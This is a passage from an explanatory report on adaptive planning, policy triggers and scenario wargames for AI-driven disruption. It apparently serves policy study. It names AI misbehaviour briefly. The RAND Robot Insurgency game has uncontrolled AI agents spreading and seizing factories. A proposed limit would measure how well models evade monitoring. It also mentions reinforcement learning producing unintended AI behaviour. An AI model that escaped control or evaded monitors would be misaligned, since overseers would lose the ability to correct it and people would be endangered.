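In adaptive planning, planners do the slow, cheap work now and leave the expensive step until a trigger is reached. They agree in advance on a signpost, an observable sign that one course of events has become more likely, and choose the level of it that will serve as the trigger.

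Dutch flood planning is the established example. Nobody knows how much water the Rhine will carry in 2100, or how high the sea will be. In 1995 the river nearly flooded large areas, and some 250,000 people had to leave their homes. The government then gave the river more space at over thirty places, so that it could safely carry 16,000 cubic metres a second instead of 15,000. In case the river one day has to carry 18,000, the government also stopped anyone from building houses on the land that larger works would need, but it did not pay for the works themselves. For emergencies, the country has triggers that leave little room for argument. The storm barrier near Rotterdam, for example, closes when the water there is forecast to reach 3 metres above the national reference level.

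In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues set out a general version, which they called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it will stop being good enough, and which measures could replace it. They can do this without a date. A sea wall that works until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres works until then whether that takes fifty years or a hundred. The speed of the change matters for the trigger, however, because the replacement has a lead time:

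trigger level = limit − (rate of change × lead time)

If a new wall takes 20 years to build and has to be finished by the time the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the point at which work has to start depends on how fast the sea is rising. Work has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres if the rate is 5 millimetres a year, and 30 centimetres if it is 10 millimetres a year.

The office can use the same formula. Its present system can handle 5,000 extra claims a week, and the flat payments take 26 weeks to set up. If extra claims grow by 100 a week, work on the payments must start when they reach 5,000 − 26 × 100, or 2,400. If they grow by 200 a week, the result is negative, so the office would have had to start before the first extra claim arrived. A Dutch engineer who misjudges the rate by a factor of two has years to notice, but the office would notice only once claims were backing up.

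Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink plans that assume slow AI progress if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers are reasonably concrete, but outsiders can test only the first. For the second, they would have to rely on the AI companies.

They also suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy once they observe effects such as job losses. This works for measures that can be introduced quickly, but not for the payment system.

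### Drexler's plan for a late change of course

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation: Preparing to Pivot*, K. Eric Drexler accepts that the great powers will keep competing over AI for now, and thinks it unrealistic to ask them to stop. He wants them to prepare plans for switching to cooperation later, when the danger of competing has become too great to ignore.

He expects AI to give countries a general ability to design, build and deploy complicated systems very quickly. A country could then produce enough defences to overwhelm any attack, even if each defensive weapon were no better than an offensive one. Countries could also build systems for inspecting each other that reveal little beyond what an inspector needs to know. An agreement that would take decades to carry out today might then take years, or even months. A government could start the switch late and still finish it, if someone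 had already thought it through.

Drexler does not count on any government becoming more generous. He expects countries in an arms race to remain unsure how fast AI will advance, what weapons their rivals will get, and how a war would go. The gain from winning also shrinks relative to what everyone could have, because AI would make all sides far richer.

Three kinds of work could begin now. Engineers and lawyers could study how to deploy defences and verification quickly. Political analysts could study how countries' views of their interests might change. Experts in rival countries could discuss the options with one another, so that people on each side understand them before their governments need them. This work is attractive mainly because it requires no change of policy today. It also takes few resources compared with the losses it might prevent.

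The proposal doesn't specify a trigger for the switch, though. Drexler wants the switch to come late but before a crisis, and in his scenario, "mounting uncertainty forces strategic reassessment". No official could tell from a set of figures whether that had happened. Two governments could easily agree on the whole plan and each wait for the other to feel pressure to reassess first.

The uncertainty might also end too soon. Drexler warns that if one power became confident of winning, its rival might see a threat to its existence and strike first. A fast enough acceleration inside one company could produce that confidence within months, before either side had built the defences. His preparations would still have some value, because negotiators can move faster if they already have a draft agreement. But the shorter the gap between the first signs of decisive AI and its arrival, the more of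 the agreement the two governments would need to settle before those signs appeared.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading AI companies argued over a specific number for such a trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers agree on limits to their models' pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated standard, and then set the next one. He expects major new abilities when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter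 than people AI can get*).

The measure has advantages. Developers already calculate it, it is a single number, and it does not depend on how much of the research AI does. Improvements in how efficiently developers use computing power also show up in the loss, but a limit on computing power would miss them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the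 more capable o3.

His second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing what the model can do. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, because it gives that text zero probability, but there is no limit on how capable it could be. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

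Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their numbers. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies split words into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) when the word is one token, but averages 2.3 per token when the word is two. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit than they should be. Several people at OpenAI answered that an adjustment was easy and that nobody had made a detailed proposal yet. Davidmanheim still thought it was unfair to leave the other side to explain why a rule needs correcting.

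Ivanov also estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Using 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated how fast general ability rose among models with the same perplexity. It rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75), so a limit would at best roughly halve the pace. That could matter a great deal to the preparedness office. If growth in task length slowed in the same proportion, the 18.6 months between 8-hour and 167-hour tasks would become almost 36, about as long as it takes to build the payment system. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. It may well not, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have strong reason to work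 harder on other ways of improving their models.

The limit might also give very little warning. Pachocki singles out a range that is 0.02 wide. A developer would cross it in about eleven months at the rate OpenAI's loss fell until early 2026, but in about seven weeks at the rate Cotra and Denain found from February onwards. Inspectors who started work when one model entered the range could easily still be disagreeing about tokens when the next model left it.

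Nobody has agreed on what would lift the limit, either. Pachocki proposes one possible milestone, a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that no one knows how to get strong evidence that going further is safe. He would rather cap computing power, partly because companies that only hold back their best models can keep improving their methods and could jump ahead once the limit ended. Without agreed terms for ending a pause, it is harder for parties to commit to a trigger for starting one, because they can't tell whether the pause would last six months or twenty years.

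Kaplan would keep pretraining loss and add three measures: what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also written of "other measurements", so the two men are closer than the argument suggests. But the added measures are harder to measure precisely. METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress had a wide margin of error. If the limit were set at double, Anthropic and a rival could sincerely disagree about whether Anthropic had reached it. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity, despite its faults, is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Mowshowitz suggests a modest start, with every company publishing its scores and outsiders watching how each company's own figures change. Nobody gains much by distorting a number that people only watch, so a measure can be a good signpost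 even if it would be a bad trigger for action.

The office could make the same mistake with its own triggers. Suppose it starts emergency payments when employers report 50,000 job losses due to AI in one quarter, and employers who report such losses must pay a levy. Employers will start to call their job cuts restructuring to avoid the levy. New benefit claims are much harder to disguise, but they come later.

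Using both signs helps only if the office decides how to combine them. Suppose that each misses a real crisis 20 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If the office acts on either sign, it misses 4 per cent of crises and has false alarms 19 per cent of the time. If it waits for both, it misses 36 per cent, but false alarms fall to 1 per cent. It can use different rules for different actions. Training extra clerks after a false alarm wastes only a few weeks of their time, so either sign should be enough for that. Paying out money without checks is an expensive mistake if there is no crisis, so the office might reasonably wait for both signs before doing it.

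## Rehearsing scenarios in games and exercises

The preparedness office's plan allows it to pay people without checking their claims once employers' reports and new benefit claims both point to a crisis, but it doesn't specify who signs the order. Readers of a written scenario could easily miss this gap, because its author can make everyone act on time. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the people who would have to act. A facilitator tells them what has happened, and they must decide what to do before the story continues.

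Suppose the office holds an exercise. It is Friday afternoon, claims have tripled, and the group has twenty minutes. The player who runs the benefit system wants to start the flat payments. The minister is on a flight, and her deputy thinks he can approve the spending, but the player from the audit office thinks only parliament can. Nobody has this week's figures, because the statistics department publishes on Tuesdays. The group runs out of time without deciding, but the office now knows it needs a signed delegation of authority and an earlier look at the figures.

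Real officials get stuck in similar ways. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They played cabinet members during a wave of cyber-attacks that criminals carried out with AI. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks become a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

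### Designing an exercise

The choice of roles determines which conflicts can come up. The office's plan to borrow clerks from the tax authority seems workable until someone playing the head of that authority refuses to lend them. Organisers often give people roles close to their own work. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game, adapted from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* exercise, in which people from the animal welfare movement played governments, AI companies, meat producers and journalists, with roles based on what they already knew about. They negotiated in character over four rounds in three hours.

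The designer also has to decide what is true when the game begins. RAND sets its AI games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume the world is otherwise much like today's. This saves a lot of explaining and stops players from inventing a convenient technology. The office would have to tell its players whether the new payment system is finished, and might run the game once with it finished and once without to see how much difference it makes.

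The more time each turn represents, the more harm a group does by putting off a decision until the next one. In the office's fast scenario, the queue for payment grows by 10,400 people a week, so if each turn represents four weeks, a one-turn delay adds 41,600 people. If each turn represents a day, a one-turn delay seems almost harmless. Short turns suit a cyber-attack better than a benefits crisis, in which most of the damage builds up over months.

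Someone may also have to rule on what the players' decisions achieve. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. In the simplest games, the designer has already written what happens next, so nobody has to rule. In many tabletop exercises the facilitator decides, sometimes using a table that compares the resources each side has committed. Larger games may have a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to judge outcomes. Most offices can't spare the time for a full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

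### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND's games on the "day after" artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the largest published series on AI crises described here, and the latest report is closest to the office's problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) combines notes from 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. People from government, business and civil society played one of two scenarios, called Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets, and they think the disruption could outpace every tool the American government now has.

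This only weakly supports the office's decision to prepare for fast replacement. RAND wrote the games to model AI causing profound economic disruption, so the players' alarm is not evidence that such disruption will happen. Their difficulty in finding a tool that would work is more informative, since many of them knew the available tools from their jobs.

Girven, who works on the series, reports that the team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. The team expects governments to set much of their AI policy in response to particular crises, so it uses the games to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

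Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* four times from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The players played the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. They did not have to prepare, and they represented the interests of their assigned post without imitating anyone who had held it. A facilitator played the national security adviser, an expert briefed the group on the crisis, and a notetaker recorded what the players wanted to know and what they wished they had.

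In the first turn, a huge cyber-attack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they might want China in an international coalition. If they blamed an AI that nobody controlled, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players in every session wanted the government to invest in tracing such attacks faster. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised.

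The players also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to protect.

The second turn takes place a week later. The attackers turn out to be uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Players in every session wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In one session, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network, so the government could not rely on it to coordinate a response. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying potentially dangerous robots, while others feared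 that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The players' list of missing preparations included secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that both governments would have needed to set up in advance.

Players of other scenarios asked for some of the same things. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has reached what it calls AGI, and asks for government support. Players did not know whether to believe either claim. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, but they disagreed about how hard to race. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted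 to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

The European officials had a similar difficulty with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer their own government had funded. They could not assess the model independently, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. The need for government experts who can judge an AI system themselves therefore came up in three quite different scenarios. RAND helped design all three and may have written this need into each, but the players came from several countries, and any government facing a company's claim about its own product would have the same problem.

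*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular dangerous groups. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural pandemic, so a health ministry could fund them without first settling the argument about AI.

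### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, lets players' decisions change the story, whereas the second-turn crisis in RAND's games is fixed in advance. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, one of the Cambridge research centres behind the game, players take roles such as elected officials and their AI advisers, or chief executives and their teams. Two teams usually represent countries and two represent companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. The limit of two actions forces a government team to neglect something, as a real cabinet would.

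Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An earlier version of their paper (2024) lists the recurring storylines. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority among themselves. Teams repeatedly stole one another's models or research secrets. Government policy was usually slow and reactive. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, but players who had agreed to slow down found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

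The games also made the facilitators more worried that fear of losing an AI race could start a war. Over time, the facilitators also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement guaranteed that Western states could go on governing themselves.

These are the recollections of three senior facilitators, who had also helped develop the game. The rules put competing countries and companies in race-like conditions, so the players' racing is not very surprising. The teams' failure to keep agreements is better evidence, because the rules allowed them to cooperate and they had good reason to.

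### AI companies' own exercises

In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyber-attack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

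OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first disaster.

Curi does not say how many exercises took place, who played, what they learned, or whether the companies have rehearsed stopping an attack as thoroughly as the politics afterwards. This matters to governments because the European officials found in their exercise that they knew only what the developer chose to tell them. A company and a government that rehearse separately may discover during a real attack that each was counting on the other to shut something down. The preparedness office could reduce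 that risk by inviting its AI supplier to play itself in its exercises.

### How games mislead

Four runs of a scenario are very few. If only six in ten groups of officials would ask for some capability, all four groups would still ask for it 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴), and a reader would see a request that came up "in all exercises". With ten groups, the chance would fall to 0.6 per cent. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, which sharpened the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

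The players may differ from the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and in the third run 11 of the 12 were. Analysts who study AI will probably recognise an AI crisis sooner than a real cabinet would. Even experienced players can struggle with a role. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that Americans who had just played a president from one party had trouble switching quickly to a president from the other. Players also don't risk losing an election over a bad decision, so they may agree to shut down a power grid more readily than a government would.

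Designers can unintentionally build their conclusion into a game, most easily through the starting conditions. One person who played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise found that the humans won easily when a cautious and capable American government led a pause in AI development. In the other version, China had the cautious and capable government, the others behaved as usual, and the AIs won easily. Either game alone could have left the players with a strong opinion about whether a pause can work. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn is fixed, so players who prepared to confront China heard the same news a week later as those who sought its help, and the game cannot show which choice was wiser. It shows what officials would ask for, which may not be what would help. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players a missing capability in later runs, such as fast tracing of attacks,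 to see whether it helps.

Finally, an exercise ends on schedule, even if the crisis isn't over. A Robot Insurgency session stops after two hours with the agents still at large, so players never face the aftermath of the electromagnetic pulse. Players who know which turn is the last can use up every reserve and promise anything. In the office's fast scenario, claims rise for a year, and an exercise that stopped after the first month would make borrowing clerks from the tax authority appear to have no drawbacks. The facilitator could add a final turn set eleven months later, when the tax authority wants its clerks back.

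### How severe the opening should be

Suppose the office wants players to discover the value of flat payments. The present system can handle 5,000 extra claims a week, and flat payments would reach another 10,000 people a week. The office considers three openings for the game.

| Extra claims a week | Weekly growth of the queue without flat payments | With flat payments |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
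| 15,400 | 10,400 | 400 |
| 60,000 | 55,000 | 45,000 |

In the first opening, the present system copes, so the players have nothing left to do. In the second, a group that starts the payments almost stops the queue from growing, while a group that spends the session arguing sees it grow by 10,400 people every week. The players can see that their decision mattered and compare it with another group's. In the third, where 78 per cent of the country's remote office jobs would disappear in a year, the payments help just as many people, but both groups see a disaster and will probably conclude that nothing worked. The facilitator could partly correct this by reporting how many people have been paid as well as how many are waiting.

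A game that opens with a situation nobody can win teaches even less. If every payment record has been destroyed and no copy exists, the players will see within five minutes that somebody should have kept one, and will have little else to learn in the remaining two hours. Something similar happened in the second turn of Robot Insurgency. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, so they stressed what the government should have built beforehand. That advice is sound, but the players had no chance to find out which preparations would have made the most difference. In some sessions, RAND deals with this by asking players to work backwards from the disaster to what someone could have done earlier.

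The European exercise handled severity well by starting with a crisis that the players could partly contain. In the first turn, the government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer because it had funded the company. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download, and the government's influence over the first company no longer helped. Officials could therefore see which of their measures depended on a company's cooperation and which, such as protecting hospitals and power stations, did not.

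An overwhelming opening is still useful when officials are sure that the existing system will cope, or when they need to decide what to give up first. FEMA chose its "maximum of maximums" partly for the first reason. The office could run the 15,400 opening in the morning and the 60,000 one in the afternoon, once the players know how the payments work. It would start the afternoon session by telling them that they cannot pay everyone, then ask them to write down who gets paid in the first week, who has to wait, and which minister will announce the decision.

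## Whether scenario planning works

The preparedness office now has scenarios, triggers and a plan that officials have rehearsed, and the minister might fairly ask whether the planning did any good. The planning could help in three ways. Officials might judge the future more accurately, for instance by being less sure of one date. They might make better decisions, such as building general capacity instead of a system for one kind of crisis. Fewer people might be left without an income when the jobs disappear.

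The minister cares most about whether people go unpaid, but that is the hardest result to measure. If a crisis has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, a sensible preparation for it will look like a waste four times out of five. If the crisis does come, the outcome depends on many things besides the scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) mentions a study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but points out that stronger firms may be more likely to use it. Most experiments have therefore tested people's judgment.

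### Experiments on judgment

There are few of these experiments. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 ways of creating scenarios and say researchers have tested few of them. Some management scholars distrust experiments because a laboratory leaves out the complexity that makes planning hard. Derbyshire and colleagues think experiments are still worth doing if researchers test the same idea in different settings instead of only repeating one procedure exactly.

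An early question was whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had business students choose a strategic issue and forecast figures such as profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow, and the experiment had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the opposite effect. They had psychology undergraduates make forecasts up to 50 years ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none.

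Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, a minister might approve a scheme that "pays 80 per cent of claimants on time" but reject the same scheme if told it "pays 20 per cent late". The students also rated the quality of their decisions, and these ratings improved more with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools, but people who have worked hard on a decision may well think better of it.

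Phadnis and colleagues studied experts rather than students. In three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, company executives, public planners and other experts assessed investments for the next 30 years. They first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of employers in every group. The experts discussed their scenario and answered again, then saw all the scenarios and answered a third time.

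Experts who used several scenarios changed many of their opinions, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At a state transport department, experts changed their advice or their confidence in 189 of 343 judgments, and support for the investments fell from 80 to 73 per cent. Experts at a port did so in 198 of 285 judgments, while their average confidence rose from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

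Reading a single scenario shifted the port experts' judgments towards investments that suited it. When an investment was useful in the scenario they had read, 63 per cent of their changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of changed judgments overall. When it was wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The experts had not chosen their scenarios, so a minister who reads only one may come to favour whichever investments suit it. The evidence is a little circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful in each scenario. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37 per cent of their judgments, compared with 71 per cent for the whole group.

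The third workshop is the most encouraging for the office. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. After they used several scenarios, the share of choices that went to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share that went to the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 per cent. This resembles choosing general capacity over a system built for one crisis. However, the experts could see from the questionnaire which options were flexible, and there was again no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from 27 people. Nobody will know for decades whether the flexible choices were better.

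The office could help fill this gap by running a trial in which half the officials choose among the minister's options before reading the scenarios and the other half choose afterwards. With one answer from each person, the trial would need about 170 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 65 to 50 per cent. One office can't easily find 340 officials, but several departments that share a set of scenarios could.

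Scenario planning may also change how people decide. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016), a study of four companies, found that participants moved towards more intuitive styles of decision-making. This may suit an experienced fire officer, who has seen how hundreds of fires turned out. But no official has seen AI replace a country's office workers, so relying more on intuition could harm officials' planning for it.

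### Probabilities that add up to more than one

If a set of futures covers every possibility without overlap, their probabilities must add up to 1. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can lead experts to break this rule. In work he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists about possible futures for countries such as Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec had left. He then had them imagine in detail how various outcomes could come about. Afterwards, they judged those outcomes more likely, and their probabilities added up to more than 1. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters than those who relied on one big theory, but they were more susceptible to this effect.

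Suppose an official gives a 40 per cent chance that employers will replace at least a fifth of remote office jobs by the end of 2031, and a 60 per cent chance that they will not. She then splits fast replacement into four stories: a cheap foreign product, a domestic one, a recession that forces employers to cut costs, and a change in liability law. Each seems plausible, so she gives them 20, 15, 20 and 15 per cent. These add up to 70 per cent, which brings her total to 130 per cent when she includes the 60 per cent for slow replacement.

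Dividing every figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100 but leaves fast replacement at 54 per cent. The stories have raised her estimate by 14 percentage points without any new evidence. She might have remembered a route she had overlooked, but she should then be able to name it. A better check is to estimate the broad outcome first and divide its 40 per cent among the stories. She could also write as many stories about slow replacement, in which unions resist, software fails, customers complain and courts intervene.

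The same weakness can sometimes be useful. Schoemaker argues that scenarios work by using one set of biases to counteract another. If managers give almost no chance to anything but their official future, a vivid story that seems likelier than it should may move them closer to a sensible estimate. An office that has spent a year thinking about mass redundancies probably needs to lower its estimate of how likely they are.

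### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Practitioners more often defend the method with success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* retells one about a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The credit union's managers had considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, so they had reduced their dependence on it, and the credit union survived. Schoemaker, a leading advocate of scenario planning, was one of the two people who first published the story.

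The story may be true, but nobody writes articles about a credit union that prepared to lose a sponsor and never lost it. Suppose 200 firms hold worthless scenario exercises, and each has a 5 per cent chance of writing, by luck, about the next big shock. About ten firms will then have a striking success to report, and readers will hear about those ten.

Shell's work before the oil shock is the best-known success of scenario planning. Its planners started from the interests of the oil-producing countries, some of which were earning more than they could usefully spend. In an invented example, a country that sold a barrel for $3 and earned 5 per cent a year on the money would have about $4.90 after ten years. If it expected oil to sell for $6 by then, it would do better to leave the barrel in the ground. Shell's rivals could have followed the same reasoning, but much of the industry still assumed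 that supply would grow with demand.

The planners did not foresee the war of October 1973 or the embargo that followed. As Abdelwahed and colleagues note, Shell's scenarios of 1972 dealt with producers' revenues and the supply of oil, and they ranged from producers restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. (The paper illustrates its own method with a simplified Shell scenario that does include a war and an embargo, and it says that it added them. A reader in a hurry could easily come away believing that Shell had predicted both.)

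It is less clear how Shell acted on the scenarios. Wack, who led the work, wrote in 1985 that the first scenarios had interested managers, but much of the company had gone on behaving as before. He had followed them with a new set to show managers how many unlikely things would all have to happen for growth to continue as they expected. By his account, Shell was quicker than its competitors to see that demand would slow and cut back its plans for new refineries sooner. This is believable, and it would have been an advantage, because the industry soon had far more refineries than it needed.

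But Wack was describing his own work, and the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within months, which helped any company that still owned oil. People who tell the success story also rarely mention that Shell bought into a nuclear reactor business in 1973 and lost heavily when customers cancelled their orders. It seems fair to say that the planners understood the pressure on oil supply unusually well, that some managers acted on that understanding, and that nobody can say how much of Shell's later success came from the scenarios, since nobody can know how it would have done in the 1970s without them. Even without better evidence, 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest American firms used scenarios by 1981, according to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite.

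### Nanofactories by 2022

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a non-profit group, published eight scenarios in December 2007. *Nano Tomorrows*, the introduction to the series, explains that CRN brought together more than 50 potential collaborators from six continents and held online workshops for several months. The participants' only guideline was to expect nanofactories by 2022. These would be tabletop machines that build products molecule by molecule and can copy themselves in less than a day. The resulting scenarios included pandemics, climate crises and international conflicts.

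A pandemic arrived before 2022, but nanofactories did not. CRN had said the scenarios were "not predictions", so it would be unfair to count them as eight failed forecasts. ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution* reported at the time that CRN's director, Mike Treder, called the 15-year horizon "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous". In support, CRN cited a scientific review that called for experiments, an American military agency's request for research proposals, some British grants, and a technology roadmap. These were weak evidence about a date because all four were plans or money for research, not machines that did even a small part of what a nanofactory would do.

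The date would have mattered less if it had varied between scenarios. CRN sensibly advised readers to look for responses that work across several of its scenarios, but all eight included nanofactories. A policy such as creating a corps of nanofactory inspectors could have worked in every scenario and still been useless in practice, because there are no nanofactories to inspect. When CRN called the technology a critical uncertainty, it meant that how nanofactories would emerge was uncertain. A ninth scenario, in which they still did not exist in 2030, would have shown which policies depended on their arrival.

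Expecting a crisis a few years too early can cost little. Suppose the office builds its payment system for a crisis in 2029, and the crisis comes in 2032. If upkeep costs 0.2 billion a year, the three extra years cost 0.6 billion. The system saves 60 billion in the office's severe case, so it would still be well worth buying. But if the crisis never comes, the office loses the whole price of the system, except for whatever good it does in an ordinary recession. Planners in 2007 could not tell whether nanofactories would be late or would never arrive, and nobody can be sure now. This uncertainty was a reason to choose preparations that were cheap or had other uses.

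### Grey goo

The extinction story in *Unbounding the Future*, in which a machine copies itself and consumes everything, is usually called "grey goo". Drexler, who co-wrote the book, had already described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

Drexler later argued that the grey goo scenario describes the wrong kind of machine. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), a grant-maker's notes of his views, records him as saying that grey goo "has nothing to do with" factory-style machinery. The runaway machines are like organisms, and would have to find their own food, process it, and carry everything they needed to reproduce. A nanofactory would be more like a very capable printer. It would need prepared chemicals, energy and cooling, and would make whatever its program specified.

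People understandably confused nanofactories with grey goo, because the numbers produced by repeated copying are alarming in both cases. Drexler estimated that a nanofactory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. That allows 86 doublings a day, which in theory would turn one factory into about 8 × 10²⁵. The machines in the grey goo story find supplies wherever they go, but somebody would have to provide each nanofactory with chemicals, power and cooling, and these would run out almost at once.

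Drexler believed people could make dangerous products with nanofactories, but only on purpose. He thought the best safeguard was to build factories that could make only a narrow range of products, and to widen the range carefully. He regarded this as mainly a problem for institutions. He was less hopeful about stopping a country from developing unrestricted factories on its own, since existing policy had no effective way to do so.

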